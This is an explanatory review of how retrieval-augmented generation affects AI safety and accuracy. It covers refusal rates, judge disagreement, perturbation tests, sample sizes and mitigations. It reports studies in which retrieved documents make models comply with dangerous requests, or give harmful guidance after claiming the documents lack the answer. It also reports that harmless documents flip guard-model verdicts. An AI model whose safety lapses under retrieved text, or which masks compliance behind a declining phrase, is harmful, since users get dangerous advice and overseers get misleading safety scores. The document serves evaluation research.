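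Retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. With access to Wikipedia, Gemma 3's refusals on XSTest fell from 99% to 68% in the 1-billion-parameter version, but only from 100% to 94% in the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger version's refusals still fell from 91% to 70% on SafeArena.

A model that stops refusing may still answer safely, for example by discussing a dangerous subject responsibly. Yu and colleagues also rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 5, and on XSTest the average fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 with Wikipedia retrieval.

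The agents also received search tools and instructions that the plain models lacked, so the experiment does not establish that retrieved text alone causes the decline. Yu and colleagues suggest that an instruction to retrieve and answer may override safety instructions. When they told the Wikipedia agents to consider ethical and legal problems, the average refusal rate regained about a third of what it had lost on XSTest and somewhat more on SafeArena. The effect varied by model, and GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on XSTest fell from 85% to 76% with the added instruction.

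Telling a model to use only its documents seems to matter less. When An and colleagues let the models also use their own knowledge, the rate of unsafe answers was nearly the same. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, every condition with documents included the restriction, even the one with unrelated articles, where models were safest. An instruction to answer from documents is therefore not enough on its own to produce harmful answers. It may still contribute when the documents are relevant, but none of these experiments tested this by giving models relevant documents without an instruction to use them.

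Zhan and colleagues compared letting the model choose when to search with always adding documents. On StrongREJECT, Qwen-2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 8.8% of requests without documents, 7.9% as an agent that could choose whether to search, and 17.3% when the software always added documents. For this model, the documents seem to have been more harmful than the search instructions. Mistral-NeMo-8B, by contrast, gave harmful answers to 1.9% of requests without documents and about 11% in both other settings.

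### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree mainly about the effect of related but harmless documents. These documents made most models less safe in the experiment by An and colleagues, but made only one model clearly less safe in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

The choice of models explains some of this. Qwen-2.5-7B, the exception in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, also did badly in other studies. Zhan and colleagues found that always adding documents raised its harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 14.3% to 51.0%, and in *LongSafety* its safe replies fell from 76.6% to 19.1% when the related text was present. Studies that rely heavily on Qwen models will therefore tend to find a large effect. Model choice can't be the whole explanation, because An and colleagues tested no Qwen models and still found the effect in Llama, Mistral, Phi and GPT models.

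The choice of questions probably affects the results too. *RAG-Safety-Bench* uses questions about specific information in a particular Wikipedia article, so a model with only related articles can truthfully reply that the answer is missing. It excludes requests to write harmful material or give specialised advice, such as legal advice. An and colleagues used a wider range of questions, including some about political campaigning and tailored financial advice. A model can answer many of these by combining related text with what it already knows, so a missing fact is less likely to stop it.

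Comparisons with the closed-book condition also depend on the prompts. *RAG-Safety-Bench* told models to use only their own knowledge when they had no documents, and only the documents when they had some. Related articles could therefore make a model more willing to answer, while the instruction counteracted this by keeping it from using what it knew. The number of documents also differed between conditions. Models received one article when it contained the answer, but usually three when the articles were only related or were unrelated. If more documents generally increase the risk, this difference would make the effect of the answer-bearing article look smaller than it is.

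Nearly all of these experiments used Wikipedia, which is more carefully edited than the open web and less specialised than a company's own files. None tested the leading models of December 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking them the study's questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

#### Disagreement among automated judges

The three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* often disagreed about which replies were unsafe. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. The shares of all replies that they classified as unsafe were fairly close, at 14% for Llama Guard, 17% for ShieldGemma and 20% for WildGuard, but the shares differed widely on some subjects. ShieldGemma classified 0.2% of the replies about fraud as unsafe, while WildGuard classified 16.2%. For chemical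 weapons, the share was 33.0% for ShieldGemma and 15.8% for Llama Guard.

Some of this reflects different definitions of harm. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, so it can easily miss a reply about financial crime. Changing the judge alone could therefore change the results of a study with many questions about fraud.

Raw agreement overstates how well two judges agree about what is harmful, because most replies are safe and the judges will often agree on those by chance. An and colleagues report that Llama Guard 2 agreed with a second judge on 85% of answers. Given how often the judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* classified replies as unsafe, a kappa of 0.47, which corrects for chance agreement, corresponds to raw agreement of about 86%. The 85% figure is therefore compatible with only moderate agreement about harm.

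Retrieved documents can also affect the models that judge requests and answers. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) had five models classify dangerous requests and the answers to them, with and without harmless retrieved documents in the text they judged. The documents changed 10.9% of the verdicts on requests and 8.4% of those on answers. Most of the changed verdicts on requests went from right to wrong, as did 64% of a sample of 150 changed verdicts on answers. Two studies could therefore get different results from identical answers if only one shows the documents to its judge.

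These problems make the exact rates less trustworthy than the large differences between conditions. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the conditions generally ranked in the same order whichever judge the researchers used.

### Why "the documents do not say" is not a safety refusal

When given unrelated articles, the models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* often declined because the articles did not contain the requested information. These abstentions do not show that the models recognised the requests as dangerous.

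An invented example shows how counting them as safety refusals can mislead. One system receives the same 100 dangerous requests under three conditions:

| | Refused as dangerous | "The documents do not say" | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| Unrelated documents | 30 | 68 | 2 |
| Answer-bearing documents | 40 | 0 | 60 |

If every declined request counts as a refusal, the system scores 85, 98 and 40. The highest score, with unrelated documents, overstates the system's safety because it identified the danger in only 30 of those requests. The other 68 refusals depended on a poor search, and some would become harmful answers if someone improved the search or added the missing document.

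Gemma-7B shows the same problem in a real test. In An and colleagues' experiment, safe documents appeared to make it slightly safer, with unsafe answers falling from 3.4% to 2.2%. But when they gave it 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it declined 22.2% of them and answered only 42.5% correctly. The other ten models declined fewer than 5%. Gemma often failed to find the information, which probably also explains some of its apparent caution with dangerous questions.

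A harmful answer can also follow a statement that the documents lack the requested information. In one case from *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Qwen-2.5-7B refused when it had no documents. When it was given related articles, its reply stated that they lacked the answer but then gave guidance from its training. When people checked the automated classification of refusals, most disagreements involved replies that similarly began by declining but went on to give information. A test that searches for standard refusal phrases would count such replies as safe.

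The reason for declining also matters to the person asking. *RAG-Safety-Bench* includes questions about suicide and self-harm, and telling someone who asks such a question that the documents do not cover the subject does not help them. A good safety refusal can respond to the danger and direct the person to support.

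## Testing with ideal evidence and testing with altered evidence

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers asked the same questions with different documents and compared the answers. The documents determine what such an experiment can show. An ideal-context evaluation supplies clean evidence, and an evidence-perturbation test changes the evidence in a controlled way.

### What clean evidence can show

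Ideal-context evaluation measures whether a model can use good evidence when given it. If a model fails even with the right passage, a better search engine won't help. Comparing results from ideal and retrieved evidence also helps to locate faults. In SaFE-Scale, models made about four times as many errors with retrieved passages as with clean notes, so most of their errors with standard RAG came from what the search returned or how the models handled it.

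Testing with ideal evidence does not measure whether a model can find the right passage, pick it out from worse ones, or judge whether it is true. The last of these matters most for safety, because a model that copies everything it receives gets full marks when everything it receives is right.

*RAGSTRESS*, the benchmark in which Yang and colleagues added off-topic sentences to documents, shows how much this can hide. They turned multiple-choice questions into short reference articles. Each clean article states which option is correct and marks it with an asterisk. They then altered the articles in four ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the four rows of altered articles are averages over three levels of severity:

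| Articles supplied | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Off-topic sentences added | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Mistyped numbers | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction added | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Wrong answer substituted | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
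| Clean and altered mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

The five models scored within 1.4 points of one another on clean articles, but up to 47 points apart on articles with the wrong answer substituted. Qwen3-32B had the only perfect score on clean articles and the second-worst score on altered ones. When tested without documents, it also answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6, so closed-book accuracy would not have predicted the result either.

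### The procedure, step by step

The aspirin question can serve as an example of a perturbation test.

1. **Fix the question and the reference answer.** The question is whether a healthy man of 72 should start daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack, and the reference answer is no. The model, its instructions and the other passages also stay the same.
2. **Make two versions of the evidence.** The clean version states that the panel recommends against starting at 60 or older. The second version begins as an exact copy.
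3. **Change one property of the copy.** The tester could add a sentence about patients who have already had a heart attack, delete the recommendation, or reverse it. Adding a long false paragraph would change both the truth and the length of the evidence, so the tester could not tell which had mattered.
4. **Check what the copy now supports.** After the added sentence, the text must still support "no". After the reversal, it must support "yes", and nothing else in the passage should give the right answer away.
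5. **Score harm as well as correctness.** Clinicians decide which wrong answers are dangerous before any model runs.
6. **Compare the answers in pairs.** For each question, the tester records whether the answer became dangerous, stopped being dangerous or stayed as it was.
7. **Vary the dose.** The tester repeats the experiment with, for example, one, two and four altered passages out of five, to see whether harm rises before accuracy falls.

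Step 4 needs human readers. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people check whether 1,000 of their edited passages supported the planted answer, still addressed the question, read fluently and avoided revealing the right answer. Only 88.1% passed on all four points. In this case the faulty edits had little effect on the main comparison, where the difference grew from 12.3 to 12.8 points when the researchers kept only the edits that passed.

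It is hard to grade how strongly a passage has been altered. Yang and colleagues told Claude 3 Haiku to write subtle, moderate and obvious versions of each alteration. When the alteration was an added contradiction, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.7% with the subtle versions, 41.1% with the moderate ones and 56.1% with the obvious ones. Moderate contradictions may be the most misleading, but nobody checked whether human readers would rank the passages in the same order. Varying the number of altered passages is more reliable because counting them needs no judgement.

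A model's output can be partly random, so some answers will change even if the evidence does not. Running the test twice with the unaltered evidence shows how many answers change for this reason.

### Three designs compared

*RAGSTRESS* and *RAG-Stress* are separate papers by different researchers, despite their similar names. The table compares them with *CUE-R*, in which Jain and Vedam changed one passage at a time.

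| | Jain and Vedam (*CUE-R*) | Yang and colleagues (*RAGSTRESS*) | Zhou and colleagues (*RAG-Stress*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Remove, replace or duplicate one retrieved passage | Alter the documents that the search can return | Edit one statement to support a chosen wrong answer |
| Held fixed | Question, instructions, other passages | Question, instructions, search software, index | Question, reference answer, other passages |
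| Models | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Main measure | Correctness, sources used, stated confidence | Accuracy | Switches from a right answer to the planted one |
| Cannot show | How models treat false claims | How harm grows with the number of bad documents | How often search returns such a passage |

None of the three rated how harmful the wrong answers were.

#### Removing, replacing or duplicating a passage

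In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam removed and replaced passages, and also asked the questions with no documents at all. Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% correctly with all its passages, 28.5% after losing one, and 22% with no documents, so a single passage accounted for most of the benefit of retrieval. However, the researchers deliberately chose an important passage to remove, preferably one that the model reported using and that came from an article known to support the answer. Losing a typical passage would probably matter less.

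Duplicating the passage left average accuracy at exactly 58.5%, but the average can stay the same while individual answers change. In a smaller check with 60 questions, placing the copy directly after the original also left accuracy unchanged. Four answers (6.7%) still switched between right and wrong, so two must have improved and two must have got worse.

Some changes don't affect correctness. Asked for the birth year of a manga artist born in 1962, the model first answered 1970 with a stated confidence of 50%. After a replacement, it answered 1968 with 90%. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy stayed the same, but the more confident second answer would mislead a user more.

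Removing a passage also shortens the input and moves the remaining text, so Jain and Vedam describe their results as sensitivity to changes in the prompt rather than proof of what a passage caused. Their measure of which sources the model used is also crude, because it relies on the model's own report and checks only article titles.

#### Degrading a whole collection

Yang and colleagues put 182,546 documents into one index, which contained a clean version and 12 altered versions of each article. Labels on the documents let the software search one version at a time. The search method and index therefore stayed the same in every condition, which would be hard to ensure with 13 separate collections.

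This filter also means that the results describe a worst case rather than a typical collection with a few errors. When the filter admits only articles with a substituted answer, the one article written for the question is false, and nothing in the collection corrects it.

In the mixed condition, about 79% of the retrieved documents were altered, but adding off-topic sentences or mistyping a number leaves the correct option marked. If the search returned all four kinds of altered document equally often, about 60% of the retrieved documents still supported only the right answer. The high scores in this condition are therefore not evidence that models can cope with a collection that is mostly false.

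#### Editing one statement

Zhou and colleagues first asked each model the questions closed-book. They then edited one statement in a passage, for instance changing the city in which an institute was founded, and counted how often a right answer turned into the planted wrong one:

misleading rate = switches to the planted answer / questions answered correctly closed-book.

This separates damage done by the document from mistakes that the model would have made anyway. The researchers also compared two instructions. One made the documents the primary source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken. The other told the model to prefer its own knowledge when documents conflicted with well-known facts. These are averages, in per cent, for seven models that the researchers used through their providers' services, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6:

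| Question set | Clean accuracy, documents first | Clean accuracy, own knowledge allowed | Misleading rate, documents first | Misleading rate, own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 90.2 | 90.3 | 21.9 | 9.8 |
| HotpotQA | 85.3 | 86.0 | 25.5 | 12.2 |
| SearchQA | 88.5 | 88.5 | 18.8 | 8.5 |
| Medical, English | 91.4 | 89.6 | 24.0 | 11.1 |
| Medical, Chinese | 91.7 | 90.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 |

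A developer who tested both instructions with clean evidence would see almost no difference, or would slightly prefer the first on medical questions. With false evidence, the first instruction more than doubled the misleading rate.

The first instruction may still be the better choice if false documents are rare. On the English medical questions, it gained about 2 points of accuracy when documents were clean and lost about 11 when they were false, counting the misled answers as a share of all questions. By this rough estimate, it improves overall accuracy if fewer than about one document in seven is false. The estimate treats all errors as equally harmful, so the threshold would be lower if the planted answers were dangerous.

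A separate test used 500 trivia questions to measure both benefits and harm. Telling Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B to prioritize the documents made them switch to the planted answer more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points respectively. When the documents were correct, both models corrected about 70% to 73% of their earlier mistakes under either instruction. The stricter instruction therefore did harm without a visible benefit, at least in these two small models.

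The misleading rate is a poor basis for ranking models because each model's rate is calculated over a different set of questions. Of the 1,000 English medical questions, GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly closed-book and Mistral-7B answered 541. Mistral-7B's correct answers probably also include more lucky guesses, which are easier to overturn than real knowledge.

### How many questions a rare harm needs

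When Wind and colleagues added one distracting sentence, high-risk errors rose from 2.6% to 3.5%. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its own model gets worse by that much. If it tests the two kinds of evidence on separate random samples of questions, the number needed in each sample is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is

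n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0591 / 0.000081 ≈ 5,700 questions per condition.

So many questions are needed because the difference, 0.009, is squared in the denominator. Halving it would roughly quadruple the number. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes the same problem in language research generally, where small test sets can reliably detect only large improvements.

#### What pairing saves

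A perturbation test can use the same questions in both conditions. Most questions will have the same outcome both times, and McNemar's test ignores them. It uses two counts: b, the questions that produced a high-risk error only with altered evidence, and c, those that did so only with clean evidence. Its statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

If the alteration makes no difference, each of these questions is equally likely to fall into either group, so a large imbalance between the groups is evidence that the alteration had an effect.

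Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the matching formula for the number of questions. With B and C as the two groups' shares of all questions, it becomes

N = 7.85 × [B + C − (B − C)²] / (B − C)².

For a rise of 0.9 points, B − C is always 0.9%, but the number of questions depends on how many answers change in each direction:

| Dangerous only with altered evidence (B) | Dangerous only with clean evidence (C) | Questions needed |
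|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0% | 860 |
| 1.4% | 0.5% | 1,830 |
| 2.4% | 1.5% | 3,770 |
| 3.4% | 2.5% | 5,700 |

In the last row, errors under the two conditions are nearly unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of questions needed per condition, though the hospital still needs only one set of questions instead of two. In the first row, the alteration only ever makes answers worse, and 860 questions are enough. The same mathematics applies to comparing pairs of models, and Kotawala found that on public benchmarks pairing typically cut the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15.

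Ordinary sample-size calculators can lead to the wrong number of questions for a paired comparison. Some return the size of one independent sample, which users then multiply by one minus the correlation between the paired results. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions, but the correct number is 1,028.

#### Why 200 questions cannot settle it

On 200 questions, the two rates are about five and seven high-risk errors. Even if the two additional errors were the only changes, chance would produce an imbalance that large half the time. An exact McNemar's test treats each change as a coin toss and calculates the probability directly. To reach the usual 5% threshold, the result would have to include at least six new high-risk errors and none removed. If the true rise is 0.9 points, the chance of getting such a result in 200 questions is about 1%.

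A test of this size can detect only a much larger effect, from 2.6% to more than 6%, so finding no significant difference would not show that the model was safe.

Asking each question many times reduces the noise from random generation, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of answers per question in its sample-size calculation. But repetition doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, which is often larger.

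Wind and colleagues had 34 models and therefore 6,800 answers per condition, which seems to exceed the 5,700. But those answers are not independent, because a question that misleads one model often misleads others. If r is the average correlation between two models' results on the same question, the 6,800 answers are worth about

6,800 / (1 + 33r)

independent ones. With an invented but plausible r of 0.3, that is only about 620. In the closed-book condition, 15 of the 200 questions caused at least a third of all high-risk errors, and on each of those 15, more than half of the models made one.

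Questions can also be clustered. When Kotawala accounted for similarities among questions on the same subject in one large benchmark, the number of neighbouring model pairs that the test could not reliably separate rose from four of nine to six of nine. A medical test with 20 versions of one aspirin question has the same weakness.

### Would the result hold outside the test?

#### Artificial edits and real web pages

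With an artificial edit, the tester knows exactly what changed and which answer is right. But artificial evidence can be much more misleading than real evidence. In the health experiments by Amirshahi and colleagues, false documents a model wrote from scratch misled GPT-5 far more often than harmful pages written by people did. Edits can also make the test too easy if the rest of the passage still supports the truth, as in many records in Epi-Scale.

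The results of *RAGSTRESS* may also depend on which model wrote the alterations, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Claude 3 Haiku wrote all of them, and two of the five models tested were also Claude models.

Real misleading pages are often written for a purpose, such as selling a treatment, that swapping a name or number in a document doesn't reproduce. SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a November 2026 study from Simon Fraser University in Canada. Researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells can help with Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, and 23.4% of them led to businesses that sell treatments. These businesses often exaggerate benefits, play down risks and borrow the language of science.

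The shares differed greatly between products:

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers (%) |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 53 |
| Gemini | 28 |
| ChatGPT | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 8 |
| Claude | 4 |
| Grok | 0.8 |

Of the for-profit links, 17.3% went to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that the researchers had not asked about. The researchers believe these clinics published pages on stem cells only to appear in searches. Such a page may contain no single false statement that a tester could correct to make a clean version.

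The study counted sources and did not measure whether they made the answers worse. A link to a clinic could even accompany a warning about it. An audit of this kind measures how often a system meets doubtful evidence, and a perturbation test measures what the model does with it. The risk to users depends on both:

P(harmful answer from a bad page) = P(bad page retrieved) × P(harmful answer | bad page retrieved).

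If false pages appear for 2% of questions and cause a harmful answer in a quarter of those cases, they make 0.5% of all answers harmful. A product that retrieves such pages ten times as often would be more dangerous even if they were half as likely to cause a harmful answer. Testers can combine the two methods by saving pages that a real search returned and pairing them with accurate pages on the same question.

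#### Labels that experts dispute

The number of questions needed also depends on what counts as dangerous, and the two radiologists in SaFE-Scale often disagreed about that. If the label covered every wrong answer, the hospital would need to detect a rise from 5.9% to 7.5%, which would take about 3,800 questions per independent sample instead of 5,700, but the test would only measure accuracy again. At the other extreme, the strict "unsafe" label applied to 0.2% of answers both with and without the distracting sentence, so there was practically no difference to detect.

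Testers can calculate the result separately with each expert's labels. If harm rises under one expert's labels but not the other's, the finding depends on a medical judgement that adding more test questions cannot settle.

#### Multiple choice and free text

Multiple-choice questions make harm easy to score because experts can label every possible answer in advance. But they leave out much of what matters in use, since a model that can reply only with a letter cannot ask about kidney disease, warn that its sources disagree, or abstain. They also miss errors such as choosing the right drug but giving a dangerous dose.

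Models can therefore look better on exams than they do when giving advice. Among the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 answered 91.2% of the English medical questions correctly without documents. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a study in which half of the written answers from five popular chatbots were problematic. The figures are not directly comparable, because the models and questions differ and the study could rate an answer as problematic for being incomplete. But incompleteness is one of the faults that multiple-choice questions cannot detect.

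Free text is harder to score. Even with short answers, Zhou and colleagues found that their matching software and human readers scored 26 of 450 replies differently, and seven of those replies hedged. Hedged replies matter especially for safety, because a reply such as "usually 20 mg, but some sources give 40" may be the best available answer or a dangerous one.

### How often health studies test safety

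Most health studies of RAG do not test safety formally. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies published or posted between January 2024 and mid-May 2026:

| What the studies did | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated safety formally | 45 of 157 | 28.7% |
| Evaluated how the system handles conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 | 5.7% |
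| Evaluated retrieval separately from the answers | 47 of 157 | 29.9% |
| Tested only offline, outside clinical work | 140 of 157 | 89.2% |
| Reported how well human raters agreed | 26 of 94 that used raters | 27.7% |

Even the 45 studies that make up the 28.7% assessed safety in different ways. Of these, 22 mainly used general ratings of safety, harm or clinical risk, and 10 looked at specific clinical dangers such as drug interactions or missed emergencies. Six treated unsupported or false statements as the safety problem. Only five were mainly about harmful content, crises or misuse, the area closest to refusing dangerous requests.

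The low figure for conflicting evidence is the most worrying, because old and new guidelines coexist in any large medical collection. The review shows that a hospital usually cannot tell from the published results whether the untested systems are safe. Only two of the 157 were prospective clinical studies, and three reported on real-world use.

### A minimal test plan

A small team cannot test its system on thousands of questions after every change, but it can look for a large rise in harm. The following plan would suit a hospital considering a RAG assistant for its staff.

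1. **Choose the rise that would stop the launch.** To detect a doubling of high-risk errors from 3% to 6%, the hospital needs about 430 questions if 4% of answers become dangerous and 1% stop being dangerous. A pilot can check that assumption.
2. **Collect questions from real users.** Each should have at least one plausible dangerous answer. Leaving out the SaFE-Scale questions that had none would have reduced the 5,700 needed per condition to about 3,900.
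3. **Define dangerous answers in advance.** Two clinicians do this independently for each question, and the team reports results under both sets of labels.
4. **Ask every question under five conditions.** These are closed-book, clean evidence, the same clean evidence again, clean evidence with one altered passage, and whatever the system's own search returns. The altered passages should include outdated guidelines and real marketing pages as well as artificial edits.
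5. **Let the model write freely.** Clinicians who do not know the condition sort each reply as correct, wrong but fairly harmless, high-risk, or an abstention.
6. **Name one main comparison before starting.** The natural choice is high-risk errors with clean and altered evidence, using the exact form of McNemar's test. A team that makes 12 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.
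7. **Increase the dose.** The team repeats the altered condition with two and then four bad passages out of five, and plots high-risk errors, accuracy and abstentions together.
8. **Test dangerous requests separately.** The team asks them with no documents, unrelated documents and documents that contain the answer, and counts refusals apart from abstentions.

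## What reduces harmful errors when evidence is poor

Developers can intervene at every step of a RAG system, from choosing the documents to comparing finished answers. Most studies of these interventions measured accuracy or abstention, so we have to infer how the interventions affect harm. Of the studies below, only SaFE-Scale's experiments with sampling and voting and two studies of medical advice measured harm directly.

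### Curating and dating sources

A search needs each document's date and a record of whether a later version exists, as well as the text of each passage. Otherwise, it can return the 2009 aspirin guideline as readily as the 2022 one.

*HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, puts today's date in the instructions and a last-modified date on every document, and tells the model to prefer the newest information. It also weights the search towards recent pages. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) adds a reranker that scores passages by relevance, date and signs that something has replaced them. When dates were reliable, the reranker consistently reduced how often outdated medical evidence made the model get questions wrong that it had answered correctly without documents. Unreliable dates are an obstacle, since a clinic that corrects a typo on an old page makes the page look new.

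*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that VersionRAG, which records how versions of a document relate, correctly answered 90% of questions about documents that change over time, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

These results measure whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. This approach also requires maintaining the records and risks rejecting sound evidence because it is old. Always ranking the newest page first, for example, would put a clinic's 2025 advertisement above the 2022 aspirin guideline.

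*First, do NOHARM* (2025) measured harm using 1,100 tasks based on consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, with expert ratings of 4,249 possible management decisions. Following a system's recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. Four widely used clinical RAG tools did better than general-purpose models. Better sources may be one reason, but the tools also differ from those models in other ways.

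More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Any remedy that makes a system give less information could cause more omissions.

### Filtering passages

A filter removes doubtful passages before the model answers. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters using GPT-4o-mini and questions with contradictory evidence from the experiments of Xie and colleagues. Ordinary RAG, which has no filter, answered 49.2% correctly. Keeping only the top passage after reranking raised this to 52.3%, and keeping only passages that did not contradict one another raised it to 57.8%. Self-RAG, in which the model critiques what it retrieves, scored only 47.8%. The researchers suspect that it removed too much of the contradictory evidence.

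None of these scores measures whether the remaining errors were harmful. In the invented dose example, a consistency filter would probably remove the guideline that gave the new limit, because the three websites that copied the old one agree with each other. Neither the model nor the user would then have any sign of a disagreement.

### Checking whether the evidence suffices

The simplest way to make a model abstain is to instruct it to do so. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested this instruction on 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions whose documents were insufficient, and declined up to 29.7% of those whose documents were sufficient. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, small models answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when a fluent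 passage supported a wrong answer.

#### Training a model to answer only with support

Li and colleagues trained abstention directly, with a method they call Regime Boundary Alignment. Each training question q comes with three sets of documents. C₊ contains the supporting documents, C± contains the same documents plus distracting ones, and C₀ contains only the distracting ones. The model learns to give the correct answer g whenever support is present, and to reply a₀, "Insufficient information", when it is not. Training minimises

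L = −log p(g | q, C₊) − α log p(g | q, C±) − γ log p(a₀ | q, C₀),

with α = 1 and γ = 0.5. Each term is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. The middle term keeps the model from treating every disagreement as a reason to abstain, and the last one supplies the lesson that ordinary training leaves out.

With the last term, Qwen3-8B still answered 66.1% of the supported questions correctly, the same share as after training only to answer despite distractors. It almost never abstained on these questions, and it no longer answered any of the unsupported ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B showed the same change.

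Both parts of the training were necessary. A model trained only to abstain abstained on every question. A model trained to abstain using distracting documents from other questions still answered 66.6% of unsupported questions. On TriviaQA, where it had probably memorised many answers, it answered 99.2% of them.

The method did not teach the model to recognise every kind of insufficient evidence. When Li and colleagues kept one supporting document but removed the others needed for the answer, the model still answered 83.1% of the questions. Having only part of the evidence is similar to the aspirin case in which the search returns only the advice for people aged 40 to 59, and it is probably more common in practice than a search that finds nothing useful.

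The study did not rate harm. A third of the answers to supported questions did not match the reference answer, and the training did not reduce those errors.

#### An abstention threshold

Joren and colleagues combine a check for sufficient context with the model's confidence, and their system abstains when the combined score is too low. *SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a system that also answers only when a score reaches a threshold, and defines coverage as the share of questions the system answers. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors and unanswered questions cause.

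Suppose that an unanswered question costs 1 unit and a harmful error costs 10, while correct answers and harmless errors cost nothing. If p is the probability that an answer is harmful, giving the answer costs 10p on average and abstaining costs 1. The system should therefore answer only when

10p < 1, or p < 10%.

The table applies this rule to 100 invented questions, grouped by risk:

| Risk of a harmful error | Questions | Expected harmful errors | Cost of answering | Cost of abstaining |
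|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 5% | 20 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 15% | 20 | 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40 | 10 |

Answering every question leads to 9 harmful errors and a total penalty of 90, while answering none gives a penalty of 100. With the 10% threshold, the system answers the 70 questions in the top two rows and abstains on the other 30. It makes 2 harmful errors, for a total penalty of 50.

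The threshold applies to the risk of each answer, not to the average risk. If the system also answered the 20 questions with a 15% risk, its average risk would be 5.6% (5 harmful errors in 90 answers), which is below 10%, but the total loss would rise to 60. A developer who requires only that average risk stay under 10% would therefore accept answers that do more harm than good.

Harmless errors also affect whether a system should answer if they carry a penalty. In SaFE-Scale, about 45% of closed-book errors were high-risk, so an answer with a 20% chance of being wrong has about a 9% chance of being harmful and an 11% chance of being harmlessly wrong. If a harmless error is as bad as an unanswered question and a harmful error is ten times as bad, the expected penalty for answering is 10 × 0.09 + 0.11 = 1.01. This is slightly more than the penalty of 1 for abstaining, so the system should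 abstain.

The rule works only if the risk estimates are accurate. Suppose a false document supports the answer to each of the ten riskiest questions, so the system estimates their risk at 2%. It will then answer them, raising harmful errors from 2 to 6 and the total penalty from 50 to 80. Confidence scores often underestimate risk in this way when the only document retrieved is false.

Abstaining may also cause more than 1 unit of harm. If a nurse needs an answer at night and has nobody to ask, an unanswered question might cause 3 units, which would move the threshold to 30%.

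### Detecting and resolving conflict

#### Classifying the conflict first

The system in *ConflictRAG* checks each pair of retrieved documents for conflicts before the model answers. Five documents make ten pairs. A small classifier converts each document, together with the question, into a vector, and uses the two vectors to predict whether the documents conflict. If the classifier's confidence is below 70%, the system passes the pair to a language model.

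The response depends on the type of conflict:

- **Different dates:** the answer follows the latest source and mentions the change.
- **Differences of opinion:** the answer presents each view with its source.
- **Contradictory facts:** a language model scores each source for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The system gives more weight to criteria that differ more between sources, then follows the source closest to an ideal score.

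The system correctly answered 68.9% of the questions from Xie and colleagues' experiments, compared with 49.2% for ordinary RAG and 63.1% for a single prompt that asked the model to find and resolve conflicts. Part of the 5.8-point advantage over the prompt may come from presentation, because the automated judge gave lower scores when the researchers removed the notes about conflicts. Across their three question sets, they estimated minimum advantages of 3.1 to 3.7 points.

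The small classifier cut the cost of detection from 6.8 to 2.6 cents per question and the time from 2.3 to 0.8 seconds. But the detector missed about one conflict in seven. For contradictory facts, the scoring chose the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a model simply picked one. The study did not report how harmful the wrong choices would have been. If all the documents contradict the model's own answer, the system follows the documents, so it offers no protection when every document is outdated.

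#### Writing out a judgement of each document

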